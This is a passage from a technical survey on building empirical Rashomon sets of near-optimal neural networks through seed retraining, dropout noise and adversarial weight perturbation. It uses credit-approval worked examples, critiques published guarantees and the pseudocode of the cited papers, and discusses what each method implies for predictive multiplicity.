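| Hardware and software | How the machine rounds and orders its arithmetic | Not on purpose |

Changing the seed can have different effects depending on how the networks are trained. Hsu and Calmon trained their tabular networks on the whole dataset at every step, so there was no data order to shuffle and the seed changed only the initial weights. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* also varied the number of epochs, or passes through the data, because it is hard to steer retraining towards a particular loss.

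Two training runs with the same seed can still differ because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* therefore recommends recording the hardware, the software and a separate seed for each source of randomness.

Most researchers keep the training data fixed because the Rashomon set depends on the loss on one dataset. Researchers can still resample the training cases if they measure every network's loss on the same test set.

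### What retraining samples

Each run draws one network from the distribution of models that the training procedure produces. The loss limit then removes some of the draws. For any group of models $A$, the chance that a network in the ensemble belongs to $A$ is

$$P_\varepsilon(A)=\Pr\big[h\in A \,\big|\, L(h)\le L(h_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\big],$$

where $h$ is the result of training with a random seed. This probability is not the share of the Rashomon set that $A$ occupies. If training never produces the models in $A$, the probability is zero, however many of them there are and however low their loss is.

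Retraining can also miss models that training rarely produces. If 1% of the runs that pass the loss limit produce a network that refuses applicant 1, the chance that an ensemble of 100 networks contains no such network is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is about 90%.

An experiment by Hsu and Calmon shows that training can miss parts of the Rashomon set even when the data is changed to reach them. For each of 1,000 test cases in COMPAS and in HSLS, an education dataset, they trained networks with that case's label changed, hoping to get conflicting scores for it. The Rashomon Capacity stayed small. One wrong label hardly affects the total loss, so it had little influence on training, which did not produce the networks that memorise a different answer for one person.

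Most runs can also exceed the loss limit. The dropout paper reports that only two of 600 retrained networks (0.33%) qualified on a credit approval dataset with ε = 0.001, while 890 of 900 (98.89%) qualified on a contraceptive choice dataset with ε = 0.011. These shares partly reflect shorter training, since the reference networks trained for 100 epochs but the credit approval runs stopped after 35 to 60. A two-member ensemble can show that disagreement exists but gives little idea of how common it is.

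### Separate solutions

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions, so retrained networks could in principle all compute the same function. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) tested whether they do, in order to explain why averaging a few networks with different random starts often works better than methods that explore many weight settings around a single solution. Networks from different starts made different predictions, as if each had settled in a separate region of good solutions. Networks saved at different points of one training run made similar predictions, although their weights often differed a lot.

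Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how much models' predictions differ. An ensemble of 100 snapshots from one training run could have varied weights and still make nearly the same predictions.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes networks with different initial weights and data orders as reliably ending in different basins, meaning low-loss regions with higher loss between them. It also recounts a 2020 finding that if two runs share their training up to a certain early point and then see the data in different orders, the straight line between their final weights stays at low loss. The curved paths of Garipov and colleagues can connect networks even when the straight line between them does not stay low. Restarting from a partly trained network takes less compute than training from scratch, but the resulting networks are likely to lie in one basin.

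### Which source of randomness matters

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, accepted by the journal *Neurocomputing*, varies one source of randomness at a time to separate their effects. It covers three tabular datasets (spoken letter names, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tabular networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the image networks were ResNet-20s, a standard 20-layer design.

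The researchers trained 8,000 networks, in four pools of 100 for each dataset at each of four batch sizes. One pool varied only the initial weights, one only the data order, one only the dropout noise during training, and one all three. A pool's empirical Rashomon set contained every network whose test accuracy was within ε of the pool's best, for ten values of ε from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

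The table gives the mean test accuracy and standard deviation of each pool, in per cent, for batches of 32 cases:

| What varied | Spoken letters | Digits | Waveforms | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| Dropout noise | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
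| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

On the tabular data, changing the initial weights spread the accuracies most, so fewer networks came within ε of the best one and the Rashomon sets were usually the smallest. Changing the data order usually gave the largest sets. Yet the small sets from different initial weights had the highest ambiguity, above that of the large sets from different data orders or dropout noise. The pools that varied everything behaved much like those that varied only the initial weights.

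The size of the set is the number of runs, out of 100, that scored close to the best, so it depends on how tightly the accuracies cluster. The accuracies can cluster tightly because the networks are nearly the same model, so a large set can contain little variety.

The sources of randomness mattered less for images. On Fashion-MNIST, nearly every model in the pool qualified even at small ε. Ambiguity there was typically below 20%, but it reached about 50% on CIFAR-10. Ambiguity levelled off at moderate ε, and on several datasets a small group of cases accounted for most of the disagreement.

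For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, the researchers also used four methods to score each feature's contribution to the prediction, then measured the proportion of top-scoring features that the two networks shared. On the tabular data, different initial weights generally gave less overlap than different data orders or dropout noise, so retraining can change the explanation of a prediction without changing the prediction. The differences were weaker for images. The researchers suggest that overlap by chance is more likely there, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 307 values and the top 10% of a tabular input is only a few. But two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are.

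The ranking of the sources is uncertain. Every network in the data-order and dropout pools started from the initial weights of seed 0, so each result depends partly on one starting point. On the waveform data, these pools were about a percentage point less accurate than the pools with varied initial weights, which may mean that seed 0 was a poor start. The smallest ε, 0.1 percentage points, is also very strict there, since it equals a single error among 1,000 test cases. All the tabular networks had one architecture and all the image networks another, so the study cannot show whether the data or the architecture made images less sensitive.

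A pool of 100 runs gives a fairly precise estimate of the share of networks that qualify. Resampling the pools produced a typical standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for pools of ten. This precision does not extend to ambiguity, which a single unusual network can raise.

### Retrained networks in ElliCE

Turbal and colleagues use retrained networks as an evaluator ensemble, an empirical Rashomon set for testing whether counterfactual explanations still hold when the model changes. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would receive the opposite decision, such as a loan application with a higher income. The researchers train a base model, then retrain it from new random starting weights on the same training and validation data and keep the networks whose training loss stays within a set limit. In one set of tests, the limit is 10% above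 the base model's training objective.

They observe that retrained models often form a "smaller, less diverse subset" of the Rashomon set and that it is easier to be robust against them. On a dataset of credit applications, 83% of the counterfactuals from a rival method, T:Rex, worked for every retrained network, but only 1% worked for every network in an ensemble made with dropout noise. This is indirect evidence about diversity, because a counterfactual must work for every member of an ensemble and so passes more easily when the ensemble is small, even if its members are very different from one another.

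Their observation is still plausible, and it doesn't contradict the finding that retrained networks are separate solutions. Training pushes the loss as low as possible, so most runs end well below the loss limit if ε is large. The most extreme predictions tend to come from models at the limit. In ridge regression, the highest and lowest predictions for an input always come from models on the surface of the ellipsoid. A hundred retrained networks may sit near the bottoms of a hundred different basins and leave the sides unexplored. For large image networks, which have many basins to find, the dropout paper found that retraining gave more diversity than dropout noise.

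### The case for retraining

The best argument for random retraining is that the organisation could have deployed any network in the ensemble. The bank's own code produced model A from one seed and could as easily have produced model C from another. A loan officer can't justify a refusal by pointing to the seed, so when A and C disagree about an applicant, the decision is arbitrary. Nobody can dismiss C as an artificial network built to disagree.

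Retraining also lets the bank estimate how likely another qualifying run is to refuse an applicant. If 18 of 100 qualifying networks refuse, the chance is about 18%. If none refuses, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such runs would, because $0.97^{100}$ is just under 5%. Both estimates require independent seeds and a loss limit fixed in advance. Ensembles built from dropout noise or adversarial changes to the weights can't be used for these estimates, because the bank does not produce its models that way.

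Turbal and colleagues ask whether advice such as "increase your income by $5000" would still work after a bank retrains or replaces its model. An ensemble of networks retrained with different seeds tests this directly if the bank changes only the seed. But banks also retrain on newer data and may adjust their settings, so an ensemble that varies only the seed will probably make the advice look more dependable than it is. The bank can reduce this error by also varying the data and settings as its staff would, provided it measures every network's loss on the same test cases.

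## Ensembles built by dropout on a trained network

Random retraining takes a full training run for every candidate network, whereas dropout needs only one trained network. Multiplying that network's weights by random noise gives a slightly different network with each draw. The bank could make a thousand variants of model A this way without further training, and would only have to measure each one's loss.

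### The two kinds of noise

Dropout began as a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, which makes a network less likely to memorise its data. To build an ensemble, researchers apply random noise to the weights after training. If the trained weights are $w_1,\dots,w_d$, each copy in the ensemble has the weights $Z_1w_1,\dots,Z_dw_d$, where the $Z_j$ are random numbers.

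In Bernoulli dropout, $Z_j$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. With $p=0.1$, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0 one time in ten and otherwise stays at 0.80. In Gaussian dropout, $Z_j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance α. With α = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.1, so the same weight ends up between 0.72 and 0.88 about two times in three. In a network, all the weights leaving a unit share one random number, so Bernoulli dropout removes whole units and Gaussian dropout strengthens or weakens a unit's signal.

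Bernoulli dropout also shrinks a network's signals on average, because the mean of $Z_j$ is $1-p$ rather than 1. Training software usually corrects for this by dividing the surviving signals by $1-p$, but *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* defines dropout without this correction. Gaussian noise has a mean of 1, so it needs no correction.

Common dropout software draws new noise for every input, so one batch of predictions can come from hundreds of different networks. Because a member of a Rashomon set must be a single network, the noise has to stay fixed across all the inputs used to measure a copy's loss and collect its predictions.

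### Monte Carlo dropout

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed running a trained network many times on the same input, with new dropout noise each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, predates the use of dropout for Rashomon sets and does not require the sampled networks to have near-optimal loss.

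Gal and Ghahramani justify the method with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian does not choose one setting of the weights but works out a probability for every setting, given the data. This distribution, the posterior, is too complicated to compute for a network. Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a simpler distribution in which each unit is randomly present or absent, and show that ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The posterior in question belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a layered probabilistic model of functions. Each noisy run of the network is then a sample from the approximate posterior. The argument requires a network trained with dropout. (In their formulas $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, the reverse of its meaning here.)

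"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) tested Monte Carlo dropout on carbon dioxide records from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the training data, an ordinary network made a senseless prediction with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was also senseless, but the wide spread of its samples indicated high uncertainty.

Critics have raised several objections to the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lemma showing that with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty, duplicating every record in the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but under these conditions a model trained on a thousand copies of each record is as uncertain as one trained on a single copy. They concede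 that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", and later methods adjust the dropout rate to the data.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object that Bernoulli dropout can reach only finitely many weight settings, each made by setting some of the trained weights to zero. They fitted a model with dropout to data generated from a known function with ten weights. None of the 1,024 possible functions was the true one, so the true function had probability zero. This result is weak evidence by itself, since any finite collection of models will almost certainly miss an exact real-valued target. Their stronger objection is that the dropout distribution always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one, and that a single set of trained weights determines where they all lie.

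The most direct test is *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025), which fitted small networks to 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. The uncertainty from two standard Bayesian methods grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread from Monte Carlo dropout stayed about the same everywhere. These were toy problems with one dropout rate, and the researchers want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. But the flat spread conflicts with the behaviour on the Mauna Loa data, which was the method's main attraction.

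### Adding the loss limit

Rashomon dropout uses the same noise but doesn't interpret the ensemble as samples from a posterior. A copy belongs to the ensemble if its measured loss is within ε of the reference model's loss, regardless of how it was produced. Some of the objections therefore no longer apply. For example, duplicating every record doesn't change a model's average loss, so for a fixed ε it doesn't change the Rashomon set either. An ensemble that ignores duplicates is therefore correct in this respect as a Rashomon set, though it would be a poor posterior. The network also doesn't need to have been trained with dropout.

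Suppose the bank makes four noisy copies of model A, whose loss is 0.500, with a limit of 0.520:

| Copy | Loss | Score for applicant 4 | Monte Carlo dropout | Rashomon dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.31 | used | kept |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.37 | used | kept |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.40 | used | kept |
| 4 | 0.541 | 0.53 | used | discarded |

Monte Carlo dropout gives applicant 4 a range from 0.31 to 0.53, which crosses the cut-off of 0.50. Rashomon dropout gives 0.31 to 0.40, so every copy refuses the loan. The approval in the wider range came from a damaged network that the bank would not choose. But the narrow range is incomplete, because model D has a loss of 0.518 and approves applicant 4.

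Hsu and colleagues measured the effect of the limit on a credit approval dataset. They computed the variance of each applicant's score across the copies and reported the 80th percentile over applicants. With Bernoulli noise at $p=0.04$ and ε = 0.006, it was 0.00205 for all the copies and 0.00011 for those within the limit, an 18-fold difference. With Gaussian noise at α = 0.21 and ε = 0.005, it was 0.00121 and 0.00029, about a fourfold difference. They conclude that Monte Carlo dropout overestimates the variance, but the comparison is only with the copies within the limit. The variance over the full Rashomon set is unknown and could be larger than that of either group of copies.

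Recent work doesn't always make clear whether it applied the limit. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) studies attackers who copy a company's model by querying it and training a substitute on the answers. The paper builds ensembles around each substitute with dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.10 and 5,000 copies at each rate. On chest X-rays, the copies agreed with the original model on about 96% of decisions at every rate, yet ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70%. The paper mentions filtering copies by ε only for its experiment on financial text. Without that filter, some of the disagreement could come from copies that are no longer near-optimal. High agreement with the original model doesn't rule this out, because cross-entropy also depends on how confident the scores are.

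### A guarantee for ridge regression

It would be convenient to know in advance how much noise keeps a copy inside the set. For ridge regression, Hsu and colleagues derive an answer from the ellipsoid, in which a move of δ from the best weights $w^*$ adds $\delta^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)\delta$ to the loss. They assume whitened data, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, so that $X^\top X=I$. The extra loss is then

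$$(1+\lambda)\sum_j (Z_j-1)^2\,(w^*_j)^2.$$

With Bernoulli dropout, $(Z_j-1)^2$ is 1 if the weight is dropped and 0 if not, so its average is $p$. With Gaussian dropout its average is α. If $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights, the average extra loss is at most $(1+\lambda)pM$ for Bernoulli noise. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds ε is at most its average divided by ε. Therefore

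$$\Pr[\text{copy is in the set}]\;\ge\;1-\frac{(1+\lambda)\,p\,M}{\varepsilon},$$

and the same holds for Gaussian noise with α in place of $p$. With λ = 0, $p=0.01$, $M=1$ and ε = 0.05, the chance is at least 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. (The ε here is a margin on the total squared error, not on the average per case.)

The guarantee is conservative. Suppose the model has 100 weights of 0.1 each, so their squares sum to 1. Each dropped weight adds 0.01 to the loss, and a copy falls outside the set only if it loses six or more. At $p=0.01$, the true chance of staying in the set is about 99.95%. At $p=0.05$, the formula gives no guarantee, although about 62% of copies would qualify.

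Whitening the data changes how much dropout raises the loss, because the noise acts on each weight separately and whitening changes the weights. Hsu and colleagues present whitening as a harmless simplification, since anyone can transform the data first. But if two nearly identical inputs, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1, have weights of 5 and −4, together they act like one input with a weight of 1. After whitening, the squared weights add up to about 1, and with λ = 0 Gaussian noise adds about α to the loss on average. On the original weights it adds $(25+16)\alpha$, about 41 times as much.

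They also prove that the chance of membership approaches 1 as the number of weights grows, but the result requires $p$ or α to shrink towards zero at the same time, with $M$ fixed. Copies with almost no noise are very likely to be in the set, but they are also nearly the same model.

### The guarantee for networks

For a network with $K$ weight matrices and Gaussian noise, Hsu and colleagues state that with probability at least $1-\rho$,

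$$L(W_D)-L(W^*)\;\le\;\frac1\rho\,M^K\,\|X\|^2\,\big((m\alpha+1)^K-1\big).$$

$W^*$ stands for the trained weights and $W_D$ for the noisy copy. $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of squared weights in each matrix, $m$ is the size of the largest layer, and $\|X\|^2$ is the average squared length of an input.

The tabular experiments used one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and so two weight matrices. With $M=\|X\|^2=1$ and ρ = 0.1, keeping the loss increase to at most 0.01 requires $10\,\big((1000\alpha+1)^2-1\big) \le 0.01$, so α can be at most about $5\times10^{-7}$. Noise of that size typically changes a unit's signal by 0.07%.

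The experiments used α up to 0.6, over a million times more. Noise that strong reverses the sign of about one unit in ten. At α = 0.6 the formula allows a loss increase of 3.6 million, although one of the two losses it covers, the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer), is at most 2. Yet accuracy in the experiments changed by only about one percentage point.

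The networks tolerate so much noise because its effects on different units largely cancel. If 1,000 units each contribute 0.001 to an output of 1, then at α = 0.6 a single contribution typically varies by 77%, but the total varies by only about 2.4%. The formula ignores this and adds up the noise on all units as though it pushed in one direction. Hsu and colleagues found no significant effect on the loss when they changed the hidden layer from 200 to 1,000 units, whereas the formula's value at α = 0.6 rises about 25-fold for the same change.

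Depth did matter, as the formula suggests. On census data, the loss rose more under the same noise as they went from one layer to five. The strongest noise they used was also much weaker for deep image networks:

| Network | Task | Largest $p$ | Largest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Six tabular datasets | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| VGG16 | Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.1 |
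| ResNet-50 | Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Mask R-CNN | Finding people in photographs | 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| YoloV3 | Finding people in photographs | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

These are the ranges the researchers chose to try, not measured limits, but they suggest that a deep network tolerates little Bernoulli noise. Removing a unit disrupts the network more than rescaling it does, and in a deep network the disruption propagates through many layers.

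### A missing term in the proof

The network guarantee also has a gap. The proof first limits how far a copy's outputs move from the reference model's outputs, and then turns this into a limit on the loss. In equation A.35 of the appendix, Hsu and colleagues use the inequality

$$(a-y)^2-(b-y)^2\;\le\;(a-b)^2,$$

where $a$ is the copy's output, $b$ the reference model's output and $y$ the target. Let $a=2$, $b=1$ and $y=0$. The left side is 4 − 1 = 3 and the right side is 1, so the inequality is false. The correct expansion is

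$$(a-y)^2-(b-y)^2=(a-b)^2+2(a-b)(b-y).$$

The missing cross term is 2 in this example, which accounts for the difference. The term is zero when the reference model predicts the target exactly. Otherwise, a copy whose prediction moves further in the direction of the reference model's error has a higher loss than the proof allows.

The terms can cancel across a dataset. They do for a linear model at the exact minimum of an unpenalised squared error, because the reference model's errors are then uncorrelated with every change in its predictions that new weights could produce. They need not cancel in a network, or when the loss is computed on test data, on which the reference model isn't at a minimum.

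The guarantee can be repaired at a price. If $B$ is the limit on the average squared change in the outputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$L(W_D)-L(W^*)\;\le\;B+2\sqrt{B\cdot L(W^*)}.$$

When $B$ is small, the second part is much larger than the first. With a reference loss of 0.25 and $B=0.01$, the permitted increase is 0.11. Limiting it to 0.01 requires a $B$ of about 0.0001, which reduces α in the earlier calculation from $5\times10^{-7}$ to about $5\times10^{-9}$.

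The same false step occurs in their result for linear classifiers with the Brier score. The network proof also wrongly assumes that $\|u+v\|^2\le\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$ always holds. With $u=v=1$, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. Correcting this error roughly doubles $B$ for two weight matrices and little noise.

The theorem also covers only squared error and the Brier score. The test loss reported for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 is 2.16, higher than a Brier score can be, so at least that experiment used a different loss, probably cross-entropy.

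These problems don't matter once someone has measured a copy's loss. The theorem can't replace that measurement, because it gives no guarantee at the noise levels people use.

### Choosing how much noise to add

Researchers find the noise level by trial because they have no usable formula. Hsu and colleagues tried 21 levels of each kind of noise and made 100 copies at each level. At ε = 0.004 on the credit approval data, 72% of the Gaussian copies and 59% of the Bernoulli copies were within the limit, compared with under 3% of the retrained networks.

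These percentages depend heavily on which noise levels are included in the pool. On the two largest datasets, the share of Bernoulli copies that qualified was 0%, 50%, 66.67% and 75% as ε rose from 0.001 to 0.004. These regular fractions suggest that copies with the same dropout rate either all qualified or all did not. Adding less noise raises the share, so a high share does not show that the ensemble is good.

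To build the dropout ensemble for testing counterfactual explanations, Turbal and colleagues look for the largest Gaussian variance at which at least 5% of the copies meet the loss limit. Because they search over a coarse grid, the share is usually between 10% and 15%. When a copy exceeds the limit, they halve its variance and keep the copy if it now qualifies.

Near a minimum, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights, so halving the variance while keeping the same pattern of noise roughly halves the extra loss. With ε = 0.020, a copy with an extra loss of 0.030 falls to about 0.015 and qualifies, while one at 0.050 falls to about 0.025 and still fails. Copies that qualify after this halving use between half and all of the permitted extra loss. Most copies start above the limit, so the rule tends to fill the ensemble with models near the edge of the set, where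 the most extreme predictions occur. With a milder setting, more copies would qualify immediately, but they would be closer to the reference model, so an explanation would hold across them more easily.

### Why the copies stay near one model

Each copy starts from the same trained weights and changes them at random, and the loss limit keeps the changes small. A weight of zero stays at zero under either kind of noise. Reaching a different basin, as retrained networks do, would require thousands of weights to change together in a particular pattern, which independent noise is extremely unlikely to produce.

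Even within the basin, random noise explores some directions poorly. To change one applicant's score as much as possible, the weights must move together in the direction that affects that score most. In whitened ridge regression with λ = 0 and 100 weights of equal size, a typical Gaussian copy at the loss limit shifts a given prediction by only a tenth of the largest shift the limit allows, because the noise spreads over 100 directions and only one of them affects that prediction. The largest shift among 1,000 such copies would still be only about a third of the maximum, and this fraction shrinks as the number of weights grows.

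The evidence fits this account. For logistic regression, whose loss has a single basin, Hsu and colleagues plotted the weights of retrained models and of dropout copies, and the two clouds largely overlapped. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so it is only a rough check. The account also fits the finding that retraining gave more diverse models than dropout on large image networks. Baltz and colleagues describe their dropout ensembles as covering a local neighbourhood of the substitute model.

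Hsu and colleagues also trained five networks of the same design from different initial weights and applied Bernoulli dropout with $p=0.01$ to each. The estimates of viable prediction range, Rashomon Capacity, ambiguity and discrepancy differed between the five, so they depend on the starting network. Hsu and colleagues recommend deploying the network with the lowest values.

That recommendation needs care. If the loss limit is the same for all five networks, they belong to the same Rashomon set. The viable prediction range and the Capacity depend only on the set, so their true values are the same for all five. The estimates differ because they come from different neighbourhoods within the set. The network with the lowest estimates is the one whose predictions change least under weight noise. That may be a good reason to deploy it, but an equally good model may still approve an applicant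 whom this network refuses.

The method also requires access to the network's weights. A bank or outside auditor that sees only the scores from a supplier's credit model cannot make dropout copies of it.

### Dropout on several retrained networks

Hsu and colleagues suggest a remedy: retrain a few times to reach different basins, then apply dropout to each of the resulting networks. They tried this on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 and kept the total at 100 copies, so that any gain would come from the variety of starting points:

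| Retrained networks | Dropout copies of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 |

The estimated disagreement grew with the number of retrained networks. They report that about 20% of images had a viable prediction range of around 0.5 when all the copies came from one network, and about 50% did when the copies came from five. Their four ensembles don't include the five retrained networks without noise, so the experiment can't show how much disagreement the dropout copies added beyond that among the five networks.

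Djupskås and colleagues saw a similar effect with Monte Carlo dropout. When they combined the predictions of networks trained from different seeds, the spread widened in the gap in the data and beyond the ends of the data, as it did for the Bayesian methods. Networks from different seeds differ most where few data constrain them, and this had not appeared in the noise around a single network.

The bank must apply one loss limit, 0.520, to the whole ensemble. Noise can therefore add up to 0.016 to the loss of model B, which is 0.504, but only 0.002 to the loss of model D, which is 0.518. If the bank instead gave each network its own margin of 0.020, copies of D could have losses up to 0.538, and the ensemble would contain models outside the Rashomon set. The noise has to be tuned separately for each network, and noisy copies of a network close to the limit may add little to the ensemble beyond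 the network itself. Model D is still worth including because it approves applicant 4, and adding noise to the other networks, at any level, is not guaranteed to produce a model that does.

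## Ensembles built by adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) starts from a trained network, as dropout does, and takes small gradient steps towards a chosen harmful effect until the network reaches the loss limit. Random noise, by contrast, rarely moves the weights in the direction that would change a particular applicant's score. Researchers have chosen different harmful effects, so two ensembles called AWP can contain very different models.

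### Origin in robust training

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* to make image classifiers harder to fool, not to approximate Rashomon sets. A change too small for a person to notice can make such a classifier confidently wrong. Adversarial training counters this by training the network on images that have each been altered in the most damaging way within a small limit. The protection carries over poorly to new images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a network withstood attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images.

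Wu and colleagues noticed that this gap was smaller in networks whose loss rose slowly when the weights changed, so they trained networks to have that property. At each training step, their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), shifts the weights by an amount $v$ chosen to raise the loss on the current batch of images as much as possible. It calculates the training update at the shifted weights and then subtracts $v$. In each layer, the size of $v$ is at most a fraction γ of the size of the weights. A fixed limit would make no sense, because rescaling a ReLU network's layers can leave its function unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a network at the end of training withstood attacks on 54.7% of test images with AWP, compared with 44.4% without it.

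In the same study, random shifts raised the loss noticeably only at γ = 1, when the shift was as large as the weights themselves. Directed shifts raised it much more at γ = 0.005, which is 200 times smaller. A trained network therefore seems to have a few very steep directions among many flat ones.

### One search per input and class

Hsu and Calmon took the idea of a directed shift and changed the rest. They keep the shifted network instead of undoing the shift, and they limit its loss rather than the size of the shift. For an input $x$ and a class $k$, they look for the near-optimal model that gives the class its highest score:

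$$\hat h_k=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\,[h(x)]_k .$$

The search works as follows:

1. Train a base network and measure its loss on the test data. The limit is this loss plus ε.
2. Pick one input and one class, and load the base network's weights.
3. Calculate how each weight affects the score of that class for that input, and take a small step that raises the score.
4. Measure the test loss again. Go back to step 3 unless the score has passed 0.9 or the loss has passed the limit.
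5. Record the scores that the changed network gives to the input.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other class, and then for every other input.

Only step 4 uses the correct answers. Step 3 does nothing to keep the loss low, so the search continues in the chosen direction until it has used up the whole margin.

Here is an invented search that starts from the bank's model A and tries to raise applicant 4's chance of repaying, with the limit at 0.520:

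| Step | Test loss | Score for applicant 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.504 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.510 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.519 | 0.59 |
| 41 | 0.521 | 0.60 |

The decision changes from refusal to approval between steps 20 and 30, well before the loss reaches the limit. Suppose the search in the other direction, towards "will not repay", ends at 0.16. The bank then knows that near-optimal models can score this applicant as low as 0.16 and as high as 0.59 (at step 40), whereas the scores from its four retrained models ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

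Hsu and Calmon's printed pseudocode for the search has three errors. First, it never reloads the base network's weights, so the loss is already over the limit when the second search begins, and that search and all later ones stop without taking a step. Second, it adds the gradient of minus the score, which lowers the score. With two classes this only swaps the two searches, but with ten it pushes the network away from each class in turn. Third, it records the network after the step that crosses the limit, an error that also appears in their written description. In the table above, the search would record step 41, a model just outside the Rashomon set.

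Such an overshoot can matter, because an estimate from models outside the set might be too high. Hsu and Calmon also tested a version in which each step changes every weight by 0.0001 and uses the gradient only to decide whether to add or subtract. Most of the resulting networks fell outside the Rashomon set, and the measured disagreement was close to zero. Keeping the weights from the step before the crossing avoids the overshoot.

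### From scores to Rashomon Capacity

Determining an input's Rashomon Capacity takes at most one model per class, so Hsu and Calmon calculate it from the scores recorded in these searches and the base network's scores. They use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding the capacity of a communication channel. It starts by weighting the models equally and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ from each model's scores to the weighted average. It then shifts weight towards the models with larger $D$ and repeats until the weights settle. In every round, the Capacity lies between the weighted average of $2^D$ and the largest $2^D$, so the algorithm can stop when these two numbers are close.

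For applicant 4, the two extreme scores are 0.59 and 0.16. With equal weights their average is 0.375, and the values of $2^D$ are 1.099 and 1.119. After one round, the Capacity therefore lies between 1.109 and 1.119, and further rounds settle on 1.109. The retrained models' scores range from 0.30 to 0.57, which gives a Capacity of only 1.04. Hsu and Calmon regard a Capacity above 1.1 as potentially significant in practice, so this applicant would pass that threshold under adversarial weight perturbation but not under retraining.

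Stopping a search at a score of 0.9 saves steps but also limits the Capacity estimate. If an applicant's base score is between 0.1 and 0.9, the two searches end no further apart than about 0.9 and 0.1. Two models with these scores have a Capacity of 1.44, so the estimate can hardly exceed that, however loose the loss limit, although the true value could be as high as 2. The rule doesn't affect ambiguity, because any change in the decision happens long before the score reaches 0.9 or 0.1.

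### Counting the searches

Adversarial weight perturbation runs a separate search for each class of each input. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and ten classes, so it needs 100,000 searches. Each search measures the loss after every step, so if a search takes 20 steps, the searches need two million passes through the test set in total. With retraining, the same hundred networks can be used for all 10,000 images.

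Searches also vary in length, because the gradient of a class's score shrinks in proportion to the score when the score is small. A class that the base network scores at 0.0001 starts with steps about 2,500 times smaller than a class at 0.5. The printed algorithm sets no maximum number of steps. Following the gradient of the score's logarithm instead would avoid the slow start.

Hsu and Calmon reduced the count by testing on small samples: 5% of the data for UCI Adult (which predicts income from census records), 10% for COMPAS and HSLS, and 1% for CIFAR-10. They concede that the method requires heavy computation on datasets with millions of cases, and Baltz and colleagues cite this as a reason to use dropout instead.

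Hsu and Calmon don't use all the information their searches produce. Every network that stays within the limit belongs to the Rashomon set, whichever input its search targeted. For example, the network found for applicant 4 may also give applicant 2 an unusually low score. Running each final network once on all the inputs would take little computation compared with the search. Adding models can never lower the Capacity, so this could only improve the estimates.

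### The variant in ElliCE

Turbal and colleagues use AWP to build an evaluator ensemble for testing counterfactual explanations. They start from a base network and repeatedly update its weights with "adversarial perturbations computed on the training data". When the training loss passes the limit, they keep the weights from the previous step, so no network in the ensemble exceeds it.

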